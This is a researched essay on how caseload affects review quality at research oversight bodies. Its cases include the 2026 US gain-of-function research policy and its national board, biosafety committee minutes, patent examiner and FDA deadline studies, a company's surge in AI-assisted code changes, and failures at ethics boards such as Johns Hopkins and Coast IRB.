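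Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets the definitions and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must confirm that it has evaluated the proposal and the attestation is correct, and an official must certify every application. If the work may be dangerous, the researcher and an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If a funding agency then considers paying for the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent banned research.

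The agency also checks the attestations of proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous work that researchers failed to flag. It sends potential cases to the national board, which should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The 90 days start only when the board has the review materials, so researchers must also wait for those to be written. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or for research critical to national security, agencies can ask for an expedited review within 30 days.

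The text is unclear about which institutions need the new review entity. One passage requires it for institutions that propose or support research with gain-of-function potential, while another requires it for every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, follows the broader reading. Under that reading, a small college with one federal grant to study pond algae would have to form a committee that might never receive a case.

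At universities that receive cases, the new committee may draw on the same people as the IBC, since the government encourages institutions to put IBC members on it. Those members have useful expertise, but each hour a virologist spends on the new committee is probably one less for the IBC. The researchers and administrators who fill in the attestations will handle most of the added volume, leaving the hard cases to the committee members.

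A researcher who is unsure whether a project is dangerous has reasons both to flag it and not to. Wrongly attesting that a project is safe, or failing to recognize and report dangerous results that arise unexpectedly, can lead to the loss of federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility for life sciences money. Flagging a safe project by mistake leads to an extra analysis and a delay, which could ruin a study if its staff leave in the meantime. If researchers fear the penalty more than the delay, they will send the biosafety committee many safe projects, much as surveys went to ethics boards because of fear of shutdowns. The committee may never see some dangerous projects if researchers fear the delay more.

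Much will depend on whether researchers can tell what the definitions cover. It helps that the policy leaves out results that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely, though experts often disagree about what is unlikely. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general.

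### How much work the national board could face

The board has two possible sources of work. It must review potential gain-of-function projects, and it "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of all negative attestations each year. A negative attestation is a researcher's statement that a project does not fall under the definitions.

The board may have only a modest number of projects to review at first. Huxiu reports that 40 projects the government paused in 2025 over gain-of-function concerns remain paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. If all 40 reached the board together, it would have to finish about three a week to meet the 90-day target. If they arrived evenly over a year, it would receive less than one a week. This is only a rough guide, because the 40 projects were already under way when they were paused, and researchers may flag more or fewer once they face penalties for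 misjudging which projects to flag.

The number of audits could be far higher, depending on what "all negative attestations" means. In the early 2020s, NIH received about 50,000 applications for research project grants a year and made about 10,000 new awards. Both numbers have probably changed, partly because NIH now accepts only six applications a year from any one investigator, as Harvard Medical School notes, but they are good enough to show the scale. Since very few projects are dangerous, the calculation treats every attestation as negative and assumes each audit takes two hours.

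| Which attestations count | Number a year | Audits at 25% | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every NIH application | 50,000 | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Applications still eligible for funding after peer review | about 33,000 | about 8,300 | about 16,600 |
| Proposals that go on to receive an award | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The middle row is based on NIH's current practice, in which reviewers discuss about a third of applications in meetings and another third remain eligible for funding without discussion. The bottom row is the most sensible basis for planning, because the policy requires agencies to check attestations only for proposals "being considered for funding", and an agency could wait to do so until an award is likely. On that reading, the board could audit up to 2,500 attestations a year, or about ten every working day. This would take nearly three full-time staff, each working 1,800 hours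 a year. Auditing a quarter of all applications would take about 14 staff.

A much narrower reading is also possible. Agencies must send the board the attestations on potential gain-of-function proposals and on certain international research, so the board might hold a negative attestation only when a researcher said no and the agency suspected otherwise. If there were 40 such cases a year, auditing a quarter of them would mean ten audits. All of these figures leave out the other federal agencies that fund life sciences research, so the load under the broader readings would be higher.

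Even the maximum audit would miss most false attestations. If 10 of the 10,000 funded projects were dangerous and their researchers had denied it, a random audit of 2,500 would include two or three of them on average. The board would spend about 2,000 hours for each dangerous project in the sample, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it. Choosing audits by the type of germ or experiment would find more for the same effort. A random audit may still be worth having as a deterrent, since researchers would face a one-in-four chance of a check and the penalty is five years without funding.

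Because of the word "may", the board could audit a few hundred attestations, or none, and keep its time for the potential cases. If it promised to audit the full 25%, the work would probably dilute its experts' attention to the dangerous proposals unless separate staff did the audits.

A low caseload would not guarantee tough scrutiny either. An earlier federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). A heavy caseload can hardly explain that record. The experiments may have been acceptable, or the panel may have been lenient. Funding agencies may also have kept difficult cases away from it. A 2024 policy that never took effect would have left agencies such as NIH to decide which experiments got the tougher review, according to Reason. The new policy still relies on agencies to pass cases on, but it also lets the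 board look at research that nobody flagged.

### Deadlines, and whether the board exists

Summaries of the policy the government issued on July 20, 2026, give different dates, partly because two of its sections set different deadlines for agencies to publish guidance on how to carry it out. One section gives them 180 days, until January 16, 2027, and the other gives them 120 days, until November 17, 2026. Institutions have 180 days to set up their review entities, and agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to establish the national board.

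NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, uses the 120-day deadline for guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* says the whole policy is due to be implemented in mid-November. That date matches the guidance deadline but is two months before the deadline for institutions.

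By early December there was no public sign that the national board existed. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because agencies could have appointed members without announcing it. Harvard Medical School's list also included no NIH guidance on the policy, but its latest entry was from November 16, the day before the guidance was due.

The uncertainty matters most to researchers whose work the government has already stopped. NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review process are in place. Until then, the 40 paused projects are waiting for a board to open, so the number of other proposals in the queue does not affect their delay.

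## Fixed reviewing hours: longer queues or less time per proposal

A committee's reviewing hours equal the number of proposals it reviews multiplied by the average time it spends on each. A committee that has 120 hours a month and spends three hours on each proposal can review 40. If 48 arrive and its hours stay fixed, it must leave eight waiting, cut the average review to two and a half hours, or do some of both.

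Committees can add reviewing hours, at least for a while. In *Human Subjects Compliance Programs* (2000), a study of ethics boards at veterans' hospitals, Wagner and Barnett noted that institutions change how often their committees meet so that reviews finish on time. The number of proposals also depends on how researchers divide their projects. UT Austin's *IBC Policies and Procedures* encourages them to split complex projects into several protocols for a faster review, so the same research may count as one proposal or three.

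### How delay grows near capacity

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a proposal's arrival to the decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both monthly numbers. The model assumes that proposals arrive at random, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that the committee takes proposals one at a time in order of arrival. The table applies it to the committee that can handle 40 a month. The last column shows how short the average review would have to become to keep the delay at its level in the first row.

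| Arrivals a month | Average time to a decision | Average number in hand | Review time that would prevent extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.125 months (about 4 days) | 4 | 3 hours |
| 36 | 0.25 months (about 8 days) | 9 | 2 hours 44 minutes |
| 38 | 0.5 months (about 15 days) | 19 | 2 hours 37 minutes |

Arrivals rise by only 19% between the first row and the last, but the delay quadruples. This happens because a committee can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. A committee with plenty of slack soon clears a backlog, but one with 5% slack takes much longer. If 42 proposals arrive every month, the backlog grows by two a month until fewer arrive or the committee reviews more.

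The committee could avoid the extra eleven days of delay by taking 23 minutes off each review. Researchers would certainly complain about the longer wait, but probably nobody outside the committee would notice the shorter reviews. A committee near its capacity therefore has a strong incentive to shorten reviews, and its turnaround times would still look good.

Reviewing risky proposals first delays the others very little. Suppose that 2 of the 38 monthly proposals are risky, and that the committee always takes them next, without interrupting a review already under way. If all reviews take the same time on average, the risky proposals get a decision in about a day and a half instead of 15 days, while the average wait for the safe ones rises by less than a day. However, someone must first recognize which proposals are risky, and the rule doesn't stop the committee from spending less time on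 each review as caseloads rise.

Most committees do full reviews at monthly meetings, so proposals wait even when the committee isn't busy. At the Medical University of South Carolina, one 2026 schedule sets submission deadlines 26 to 33 days before each ethics board meeting. A study submitted on December 5, 2025, one day after the deadline for the January meeting, would have waited 60 days for the February meeting. The average wait would be about six weeks, even if the board had no other studies to review. Colorado State University's *Submission Deadlines & Meeting Dates* lists a shorter lead time for biosafety proposals, about two weeks, but late submissions still wait for the next meeting.

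When a committee meets monthly, the effect of a high caseload depends on whether the committee limits its agenda. If every complete proposal goes on the next agenda, researchers wait no longer in a month with twenty proposals than in a month with five, but members must stay later or spend less time discussing each one. Limiting the agenda preserves discussion time, but some researchers must wait another month.

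### How long reviews take now

In 2022, the national median time to approve a new study was 42 days under full review and 18 under delegated review, and the median for an exempt determination was 10 days, according to figures from the accrediting association AAHRPP that Indiana University reprinted. National figures from 2024 onward aren't comparable because AAHRPP now counts from submission until the investigator has met every condition for approval, according to the University of Minnesota.

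At Mount Sinai in New York, the median new study took 49 days under full review and 32 under delegated review in the second quarter of 2026, excluding extreme cases (*IRB Quarterly Dashboard*, 2026). Delegated studies took 51 days on average, but for 35 of those days they were with sponsors, study teams or other reviewing offices. Hiring more ethics staff would do little to shorten that part of the wait.

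A lighter level of review can take longer. In Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026), which covers its medical campus, three quarters of delegated reviews finished within 11 days, while three quarters of exempt determinations, the lighter level, finished within 17. For full reviews, the figure was 41 days.

At Indiana University's Bloomington campus, new biosafety projects that needed the full committee took a median of 57 days in fiscal 2024, while those that needed only the biosafety officer took a median of 26, according to the university's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2024). The mean for full committee review was 88 days, so a few projects must have taken many months. The full committee was about as slow two years earlier, when the university's 2022 report gave quarterly medians of 53 to 59 days. Many institutions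 may not know their own figures. In a survey described in Advarra's *Improving Study Activation Time for Gene Therapy Research*, 88% of respondents with an IBC said it had no turnaround goal or main performance measures. Advarra sells review services, so it has an interest in that finding.

It's harder to say how much of the delay comes from volume. The health research ethics committee at the University of Auckland (2026) gave a first decision on 272 applications in 2024 and 350 in 2025, an increase of 29%. The median wait rose only from 45 days to 49, although the time within which 80% of applications got a decision rose from 63 days to 72. To decide that many more applications, the committee must have had spare hours, added hours, or spent less time on each one, and we can't tell which from the dates.

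At Mount Sinai, by contrast, new studies for local review fell by 5% in 2025, from 1,224 to 1,158, according to the *ISMMS 2025 Annual Dashboard Report*. The median time that new delegated studies spent with the ethics office fell by half, from 40 days to 20. In the queue model, going from 38 arrivals to 36 also halves the time, so the lower volume could explain the improvement if the office had been close to capacity. New staff or better software could explain it just as well.

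Turnaround times for short periods also vary widely. At UT Southwestern, the monthly median for new full-board studies ranged from 38 to 85 days between December 2023 and December 2024. Some of that variation may be seasonal. BYU's *IRB Metrics* (2026) warns investigators that submissions peak in March, April and September and that reviews may take longer then. A university with such a pattern could check whether reviewers ask for fewer safety changes during the busy months, which would be a better test for dilution than turnaround times.

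### Minutes per proposal at five biosafety meetings

NIH now requires biosafety committees to post their minutes, so anyone can divide the length of a meeting by the number of items discussed. The five meetings in the table are a convenience sample, found through two web searches. Each set of minutes gives a start time, an end time and a list of items. The minutes come from the University of Hawaii (*IBC minutes*, 2026), the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC, *IBC Meeting Minutes*, 2026), Thomas Jefferson University (*Minutes Institutional Biosafety Committee*, 2026), and the committee on NIH's Bethesda campus (two sets, NIH, 2026). Other minutes were unusable, including Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026), which give no actual end time.

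| Meeting in 2026 | Length in minutes | Items discussed | Minutes per item | Other items, handled by staff or in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson University, July | 18 | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| University of Hawaii, April | 68 | 5 | 13.6 | 11 |
| NIH Bethesda, June | 127 | 12 | 10.6 | 31 |
| NIH Bethesda, April | 97 | 16 | 6.1 | 47 |
| UNMC, June | 40 | 10 | 4 | None listed |

The five meetings lasted 350 minutes in total and covered 44 items, which works out to about eight minutes per item. That is close to the time available for each new proposal at the ethics boards that the Inspector General visited in 1998. The actual average was lower, because the meetings also covered other business. In Hawaii, for example, members debated what counts as an autoclave's certification date.

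These numbers don't include the reading that members do beforehand, which is probably most of the work. At the April meeting in Bethesda, two members had reviewed each of the 16 items in advance. Six people shared those 32 reviews, doing four to six each. If a careful reading takes two hours, each of them spent eight to twelve hours preparing for a meeting that lasted about an hour and a half. Extra proposals would add the most work for those six people.

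A lack of meeting time doesn't explain the short discussions in Bethesda. NIH had scheduled both meetings to run until 5:00 pm, but the April one ended at 3:39 and the June one at 4:09. The committee spent longer per item in June, when five of the 12 items involved maximum-containment work with agents such as Ebola and Nipah viruses. One would hope to see more time spent on riskier work, but two meetings are too few to establish that pattern.

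UNMC's committee averaged four minutes per item but attached conditions to all ten approvals, each time asking for a correction, more information or some other step. It told one investigator that a bladder cancer treatment counted as human gene transfer under the NIH Guidelines, so someone had evidently read that file closely. Another item was a plan to infect marmosets with *Naegleria fowleri*, an amoeba that causes a usually fatal brain infection. The committee asked for details about whether infected animals would shed the organism. That discussion may have taken 15 of the 40 minutes, which would have left less than three for each of the other items.

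The last column of the table matters as much as the averages. Before each Bethesda meeting, the biosafety officer had already given preliminary approval to dozens of registrations and amendments. The officer described them to the committee and asked for questions. Nobody had any, and the members approved them all together. As with the block voting at Johns Hopkins, protection then depends almost entirely on whoever read the files first.

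### Does less time lead to easier approval?

US patent examiners provide the best test, because the patent office sets how many hours they get for each application and cuts that time by 10% to 15% with each promotion. Examiners at the highest grade get about half as much time as those at the lowest. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the study found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents.

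IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that patent examiners at grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7, in data on 1.4 million applications. The researchers estimated that doubling all examiners' review time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

To test whether the higher grant rate reflected worse decisions or just fewer pointless objections, Frakes and Wasserman looked at how foreign patent offices treated the same inventions and at later challenges in the United States. By both measures, the extra patents seemed to involve more mistakes. Applicants rejected by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal, which suggests that most of the errors were patents wrongly granted.

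Promoted examiners have less time, but they also have more experience and usually less supervision, and it's difficult to separate these effects completely, even by following the same examiner over time. IPWatchdog also quotes a critic who thinks the process for challenging US patents is rigged to ignore the presumption that they are valid. If so, losing a challenge is poor evidence that the examiner made a mistake. The comparison with foreign offices avoids that objection, although other countries have somewhat different rules.

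Rushed patent examiners tended to err by granting applications, for a reason that may not apply to every committee. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the law presumes a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it will tend to grant it. An ethics board, by contrast, is supposed to approve a study only after finding that it meets the criteria. But delegated review makes approval quicker than refusal, so rushed ethics reviewers could easily favor approval too.

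Delegated review is also the closest match to patent examination because one person reads the file and decides. But patent examiners do this for a living and have an average of 19 hours per application, while committee members are volunteers with no official allotment to cut. When the load grows, they might give up an evening or skim. The patent results suggest that skimming is a serious possibility, but the size of the effect is probably different for committees.

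The second case is drug approvals. Under a 1992 law, drug companies help fund the FDA, and the agency commits to deciding on 90% of new drugs by a deadline. The deadline has been 10 months for standard applications since 1997, and 6 months for priority ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

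Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, worked with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker to find out whether the deadlines had harmed safety. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they compared the timing of FDA approvals before and after the law, using new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that after the law, many approvals came right before the deadline. The trade publication MM+M reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved within two months before a deadline since 1993 later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 others.

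Those percentages amount to about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the ratio. The FDA rejected the conclusion and was preparing a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*

The comparison also has a weakness that the patent study largely avoids. A drug approved in the tenth month had not necessarily received less attention than one approved in the sixth. It may have taken longer because the evidence was hard to judge, and such drugs may turn out to be more dangerous however long the agency spends on them. The study is therefore decent evidence that approvals made close to a deadline turned out worse, but weaker evidence that a lack of time was the cause. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that more flexible deadlines and stable growth in the agency's resources might improve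 safety.

Few ethics boards or IBCs have deadlines like the FDA's. A monthly meeting creates some pressure, but members can postpone a decision, as University of Hawaii members did in April when they found a heart disease protocol too vague. The national board for gain-of-function research would be more comparable to the FDA because of its 90-day target, though that target is also flexible.

### When the number of code changes doubled

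At one software company, far more work arrived and nothing obvious went wrong. In June 2025 the mid-sized firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they go into use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

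By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of changes that later work reversed nevertheless fell slightly.

The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers did about as much careful work as before and dealt with the rest by approving it without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, but the number this reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled.

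At the company, changes labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for their size, author and month.

He and colleagues treat the steady reversal rate as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but caution that reversals, like their other measures, miss many defects. The rate also can't show whether human reviewers caught the same share of bad changes, because nobody knows how many bad changes developers submitted. If AI tools made fewer mistakes, or automated reviewers caught more of them, human scrutiny could have weakened without any rise in reversals.

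*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a pattern that looks more like dilution. It tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests a quarter, and by the end 17% showed traceable use of AI. Humans still reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces. But they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, and the rate for changes without AI traces fell to match the rate for those with them. Reviewers may have shifted their attention from other work to the new AI-written code. It's also possible that automated tools had begun to make the routine comments, or that some of the supposedly human-written code came from AI.

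Programmers resemble committee members more than patent examiners do in that they review colleagues' work alongside their own, usually with no fixed allotment of time. But their mistakes are much easier to fix. A company can remove a faulty change within hours of noticing it, whereas an ethics board can't undo a harmful dose and a biosafety committee can't undo an infection. Programmers also learn quickly when they have approved something bad, so they have a chance to become more careful. The case shows that a group can handle twice the volume without an obvious rise in failures, but this group had help from automated reviewers, which most committees lack.

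### Cheaper reviews at larger boards

High volume can also make a committee more efficient. Wagner, Chadwick and Cruz, in *The cost of operating institutional review boards (IRBs) in the VA* (2002), studied what ethics boards cost the Department of Veterans Affairs. A related 2004 article by Wagner's group covered 81 boards at veterans' hospitals and their affiliates. Small boards, with up to 151 reviews of any kind a year, spent an average of $2,781 per review, compared with $416 for medium-sized boards, which had 152 to 826.

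At those averages, a board with 100 reviews would cost about $278,000 a year and one with 800 would cost about $333,000. Much of the saving per review must come from spreading fixed costs, since a board needs an office, a records system and trained members however few studies it reviews. But handling eight times as many reviews for 20% more money could also mean that the larger board spends less time on each one. Cost figures don't show whether a board is efficient or rushed, because either would mean fewer hours per proposal.

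Expert opinion gives a rough idea of a reasonable load. Wagner and Barnett reported that one professional staff member could be expected to review 300 to 350 protocols a year. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is five or six hours per protocol if the person does nothing else. An office where each person reviews far more than that may have found better methods, but it should be able to explain them.

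Specialization is one such method. Members who see many similar projects know where the problems usually are. But they may also become less vigilant if nearly everything they see is safe, because of the prevalence effect. No study seems to have compared how many hazards specialized and general boards catch, so the benefit to safety is plausible but unmeasured.

A busy committee can also save time by settling a recurring question once. In April the NIH committee in Bethesda discussed a laboratory that used a modified virus to insert genes into human cells. Some members wanted extra precautions because the genes could promote cancer, while another pointed out that the supplier considered ordinary Biosafety Level 2 sufficient. The committee chose the ordinary level and voted 6 to 1 to apply it to all future projects with the same combination. Later reviews can skip that debate, but if the majority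 was wrong, every project covered by the decision will repeat the mistake.

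## What investigators found at overloaded ethics boards

Patent examiners grant more applications when they have less time, but there seems to be no comparable study of ethics boards. Most of what is known about the boards comes from federal investigators, who read files, sat in on meetings and, in one case, submitted a fake proposal. They found many bad reviews, but it is harder to tell whether heavy caseloads caused them, because some boards with light caseloads also reviewed proposals badly.

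### Busy and quiet boards in 1998

In its 1998 inquiry, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that boards reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. Its staff gathered information from representatives of about 75 boards, visited six large academic health centers, attended meetings and accompanied FDA inspectors. They did not audit any board or investigate how it had handled particular studies, so the conclusion is not based on documented harm.

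At the centers investigators visited, new proposals had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and some centers were reviewing more than 2,000 protocols. Staffing and budgets at many boards had not changed. If reviewing hours had also stayed the same, each new proposal would have received about 30% less time. Some boards held longer meetings, which would have made the reduction smaller, but other paperwork was also growing. One board was receiving about 200 reports of adverse events a month from trials at many hospitals, usually without the context needed to interpret them.

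The office did not count how many of the new proposals were low-risk, but the causes it listed were mostly medical, such as companies' efforts to develop new products and trials that ran at hundreds of sites. Boards at these centers may have had less time for each risky study mainly because there were more risky studies to review, not because they were also reviewing safe ones. If so, exempting surveys from review would have helped these boards little.

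Boards often gave little attention to continuing review, the yearly check on studies already under way. At one meeting, members approved several yearly reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour session. At another, members were visibly hurrying to finish after almost six hours. One member looked through the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had. These are the inquiry's best examples of rubber-stamping. Continuing review is easy to cut because researchers whose studies are already running have no reason to complain about a quick approval.

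Weak follow-up can be dangerous. In an earlier inquiry into trials of four experimental medical devices, the same office found inadequate board oversight in every case. Researchers had implanted one device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and one project had continued for six weeks after the board suspended it. Longer meetings might not have exposed either problem, because boards rarely visited research sites.

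A research ethics association and a medical college association objected that some of the draft's wording was alarmist and went further than the methods justified. Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the office should have investigated more. Both complaints were fair, because only an audit could have established how many reviews were bad.

Four months later the Inspector General, June Gibbs Brown, published *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a follow-up on boards with fewer than 125 new proposals a year. The report drew on interviews with people from 12 such boards at hospitals outside the big research centers.

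| | Large academic centers | Low-volume boards |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | Some above 2,000 protocols | Median of 44 new proposals a year |
| Recent growth | 42% on average in five years | Slight |
| Staff | Often unchanged despite the growth | Often less than one full-time person |
| Expertise | Often short of specialists in new techniques | Limited in both science and ethics |
| Yearly reviews approved as submitted | More than 80% | More than 80% |

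Brown concluded that the low-volume boards also reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise. These boards each got less than one new proposal a week, so "too much" is an odd description unless it means too much for the people available, in which case the problem is thin staffing.

Conflicts of interest were also worse where one person did several jobs. At one hospital, the ethics board's administrator had at one point also managed research data and coordinated clinical studies. Drug companies or their representatives paid for a third of the research that the 12 boards approved, and some boards felt pressure to accept studies because of the revenue.

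Reviewing too few protocols may also weaken a board, in a way that more time would not fix. Some experts believed that members who see very few protocols never develop what one official called a "perception of risk", a sense of how dangerous one study is compared with others. A consultant had watched a low-volume board review a gene therapy study without addressing ethical issues that the consultant considered controversial.

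The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caseload, because the office found the 12 boards through referrals and small hospitals tend to run simpler research than academic centers. But it shows that a low caseload is not enough to make a board thorough.

### A death at Johns Hopkins

In 2001 a healthy volunteer died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins study of how deep breaths relax the airways. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the HHS rules on ethics boards, sent a team to the university that July.

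OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published reports linking the drug to lung damage, although routine database searches and recent textbooks would have led to them. The FDA had never approved the drug for inhalation. The board had not asked how the inhaled drug affected animals, and it did not know that the supplier had labeled the product for laboratory use only. The consent form described the drug as a "medication".

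The researchers made further mistakes once the study began. The first volunteer to take the drug had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers did not promptly report these symptoms to the board, and they gave the drug to another volunteer before the symptoms had cleared. They also changed the solution and the equipment without the board's approval. The third volunteer died, and the university's own inquiry concluded that this part of the experiment was the most likely cause.

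OHRP also examined how the university's boards worked in general. It went through files on more than 60 protocols, met with 21 board members and listened to tapes of two meetings. Subcommittees dealt with most new protocols beforehand, and members did not present or discuss them individually at any meeting, even when the rules required full review. At the School of Medicine, minutes did not yet exist for 18 of the last 21 meetings. On July 19, OHRP suspended federally funded human research at the university and several affiliated institutions.

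The FDA (2001) recorded that board members at a School of Medicine meeting on December 12, 2000, approved 26 protocols in a single vote after discussing only three of them.

The inspectors' notes on one of the other 23 studies suggest that people had looked at it before the meeting. A member had written that the consent form could explain the risks more simply. The day before the meeting, a member of the pharmacy committee wrote that the revised form was still too technical, especially about risks. That person missed the meeting, nobody there discussed the study, and the inspectors found no sign that anyone had resolved the problem. One of the study's investigators attended as a board member, and the minutes did not show whether that person had stayed out of the vote.

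A member reviewing another study had asked in writing why it should start before the results of a related trial were known. The inspectors found no record that anyone had passed the question on to the investigator. In both cases a reviewer read the file closely enough to raise a concern, and the board then lost track of it. More reading time would not have prevented that, but a shorter agenda or a better filing system might have.

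The board at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center approved the deadly hexamethonium study, but OHRP raised concerns about overload only at the two School of Medicine boards. It wrote that many of its findings "may be indicative of" boards with too much research to oversee, and that the volume called for more boards and more staff.

Bayview's board also skipped discussions, although OHRP did not call it overloaded. It approved the hexamethonium study without reviewing it at a full meeting, even though the study did not qualify for delegated review. The cause was therefore probably a way of working that Bayview shared with the busy boards. This practice may have begun as a response to volume at the School of Medicine and then spread, but OHRP reported no evidence of this. OHRP also gave no caseload for Bayview, so the board there may have been busy too.

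Poor diligence explains the approval of the fatal study better than overload does. A literature search takes a few hours at most, and a board with only one proposal to review could just as easily have failed to ask for a search. Hurry may still have contributed, since a rushed member is more likely to assume that the investigator has already checked. The case is strong evidence that the boards rubber-stamped proposals. It is only weak evidence that safe proposals diluted their attention, especially since OHRP did not say how many of the proposals were safe.

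The university defended its subcommittees as a form of triage that identified every relevant issue before the meeting. OHRP (2001) rejected this defense in a second letter. It did not object to using subcommittees, but its team agreed unanimously that the university was using them in place of review by the full board. OHRP discovered this only by visiting for three days, talking to members and listening to the tapes. It acknowledged that it had not seen the problem in the university's written policies or in a report the university sent in December 2000.

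The full suspension lasted three days. From July 22, studies could resume if they had been reviewed at a proper board meeting within the past year or had properly received delegated approval. The rest needed approval from a full board first. The university also planned a third board for its main medical campus, which would bring its total to four.

In October, OHRP (2001) commented on the meetings held since the suspension. It commended Bayview for the quality of its reviews, although one main reviewer there had not read an updated protocol before the meeting. It was much more critical of the School of Medicine. One board there approved a study even though an investigator had told the board that it did not have the whole protocol. In the same discussion, a member called the consent form inaccurate but thought it "not worth holding up the study to fix it". On another day, a board let an investigator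 who was not a member add a study to the end of the agenda and act as the study's main reviewer. Apparently, no member had seen the documents.

Overload could easily have caused these faults. The School of Medicine boards met on at least eight days between July 21 and August 8, while the university was trying to get suspended studies running again. Members could discuss each study at the extra meetings, but they had reason to rush because of the backlog. It was too early to judge what a third board would achieve.

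Other faults had little to do with volume. The chair dominated many discussions, and one board approved cancer trials without an oncologist present, although its members said they needed one. Bayview's improvement shows that a board's reviews can get much better within weeks. The letters do not show whether the improvement came from better procedures, OHRP's scrutiny or the shock of the death.

### The fake device that Coast approved

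In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) gave Congress the details of GAO's undercover test of three commercial boards. The test used a fictitious device that was meant to help women heal after surgery and matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

The device was a gel, and surgeons would have poured a liter of it into the patient's abdomen. GAO modeled the proposal on a real study of a product that the FDA later withdrew from the market because of deaths and infections, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012).

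The full board of Coast IRB, a for-profit company, reviewed the study at a meeting and approved it by seven votes to none. Coast mainly asked GAO to rewrite the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade education could read it. As in the meetings that Lidz and colleagues studied, the members improved the form but did not address the risk.

GAO had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have cast doubt on the claim. One Coast doctor asked whether it was true, but told colleagues the answer would not affect the recommendation to approve. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted yes without reading the full protocol.

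Coast does not seem to have been overloaded with proposals. It reviewed 356 over five years and rejected one, according to data presented at the hearing. That is about 71 a year, well below the limit of 125 that Brown used to define a low-volume board. The number understates the work, because a commercial board may have to check many researchers for each study. The FDA's restrictions on Coast in April 2009 affected about 300 studies and 3,000 researchers, according to R&D World (2009).

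Even so, a lack of time explains the approval poorly. Five months after Coast approved the study, a congressional committee asked about it. Coast's chief executive told congressional staff that employees then needed only seconds to determine that the device was not real. Within four or five hours, they had established that the whole study was a sham.

Commercial incentives are a better explanation. Coast usually voted within 48 hours of sending a protocol to its members, advertised its speed with a testimonial, and mailed out a coupon for a free review. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, argued that Coast cared more about its finances than about patients. But the other two boards were also commercial and rejected the same proposal, so some boards resist whatever pressure fees create. One asked for the results of the animal tests, which GAO had invented. A member of the other called the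 study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The test can't show how often commercial boards fail. GAO chose three that asked for relatively little initial paperwork, which may have made it more likely to find a careless one. Even the two careful boards failed to question the fake researcher's résumé or medical license.

Coast's procedures were poor too. A year earlier, FDA (2008) had warned the company that it was breaking the rules on delegated review. After the undercover test, FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* listed violations including a failure to decide how risky an experimental device was. Coast complained that GAO had deceived it, and later closed.

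GAO also created a fake ethics board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. HHS registered the board, then accepted it as the reviewer for GAO's fictitious device company when it approved the company's promise to follow the federal rules. One real company sent the board a study involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator later explained that the board's price was low and its turnaround quick. Demand for quick reviews puts pressure on honest boards to work fast, even when they have few proposals.

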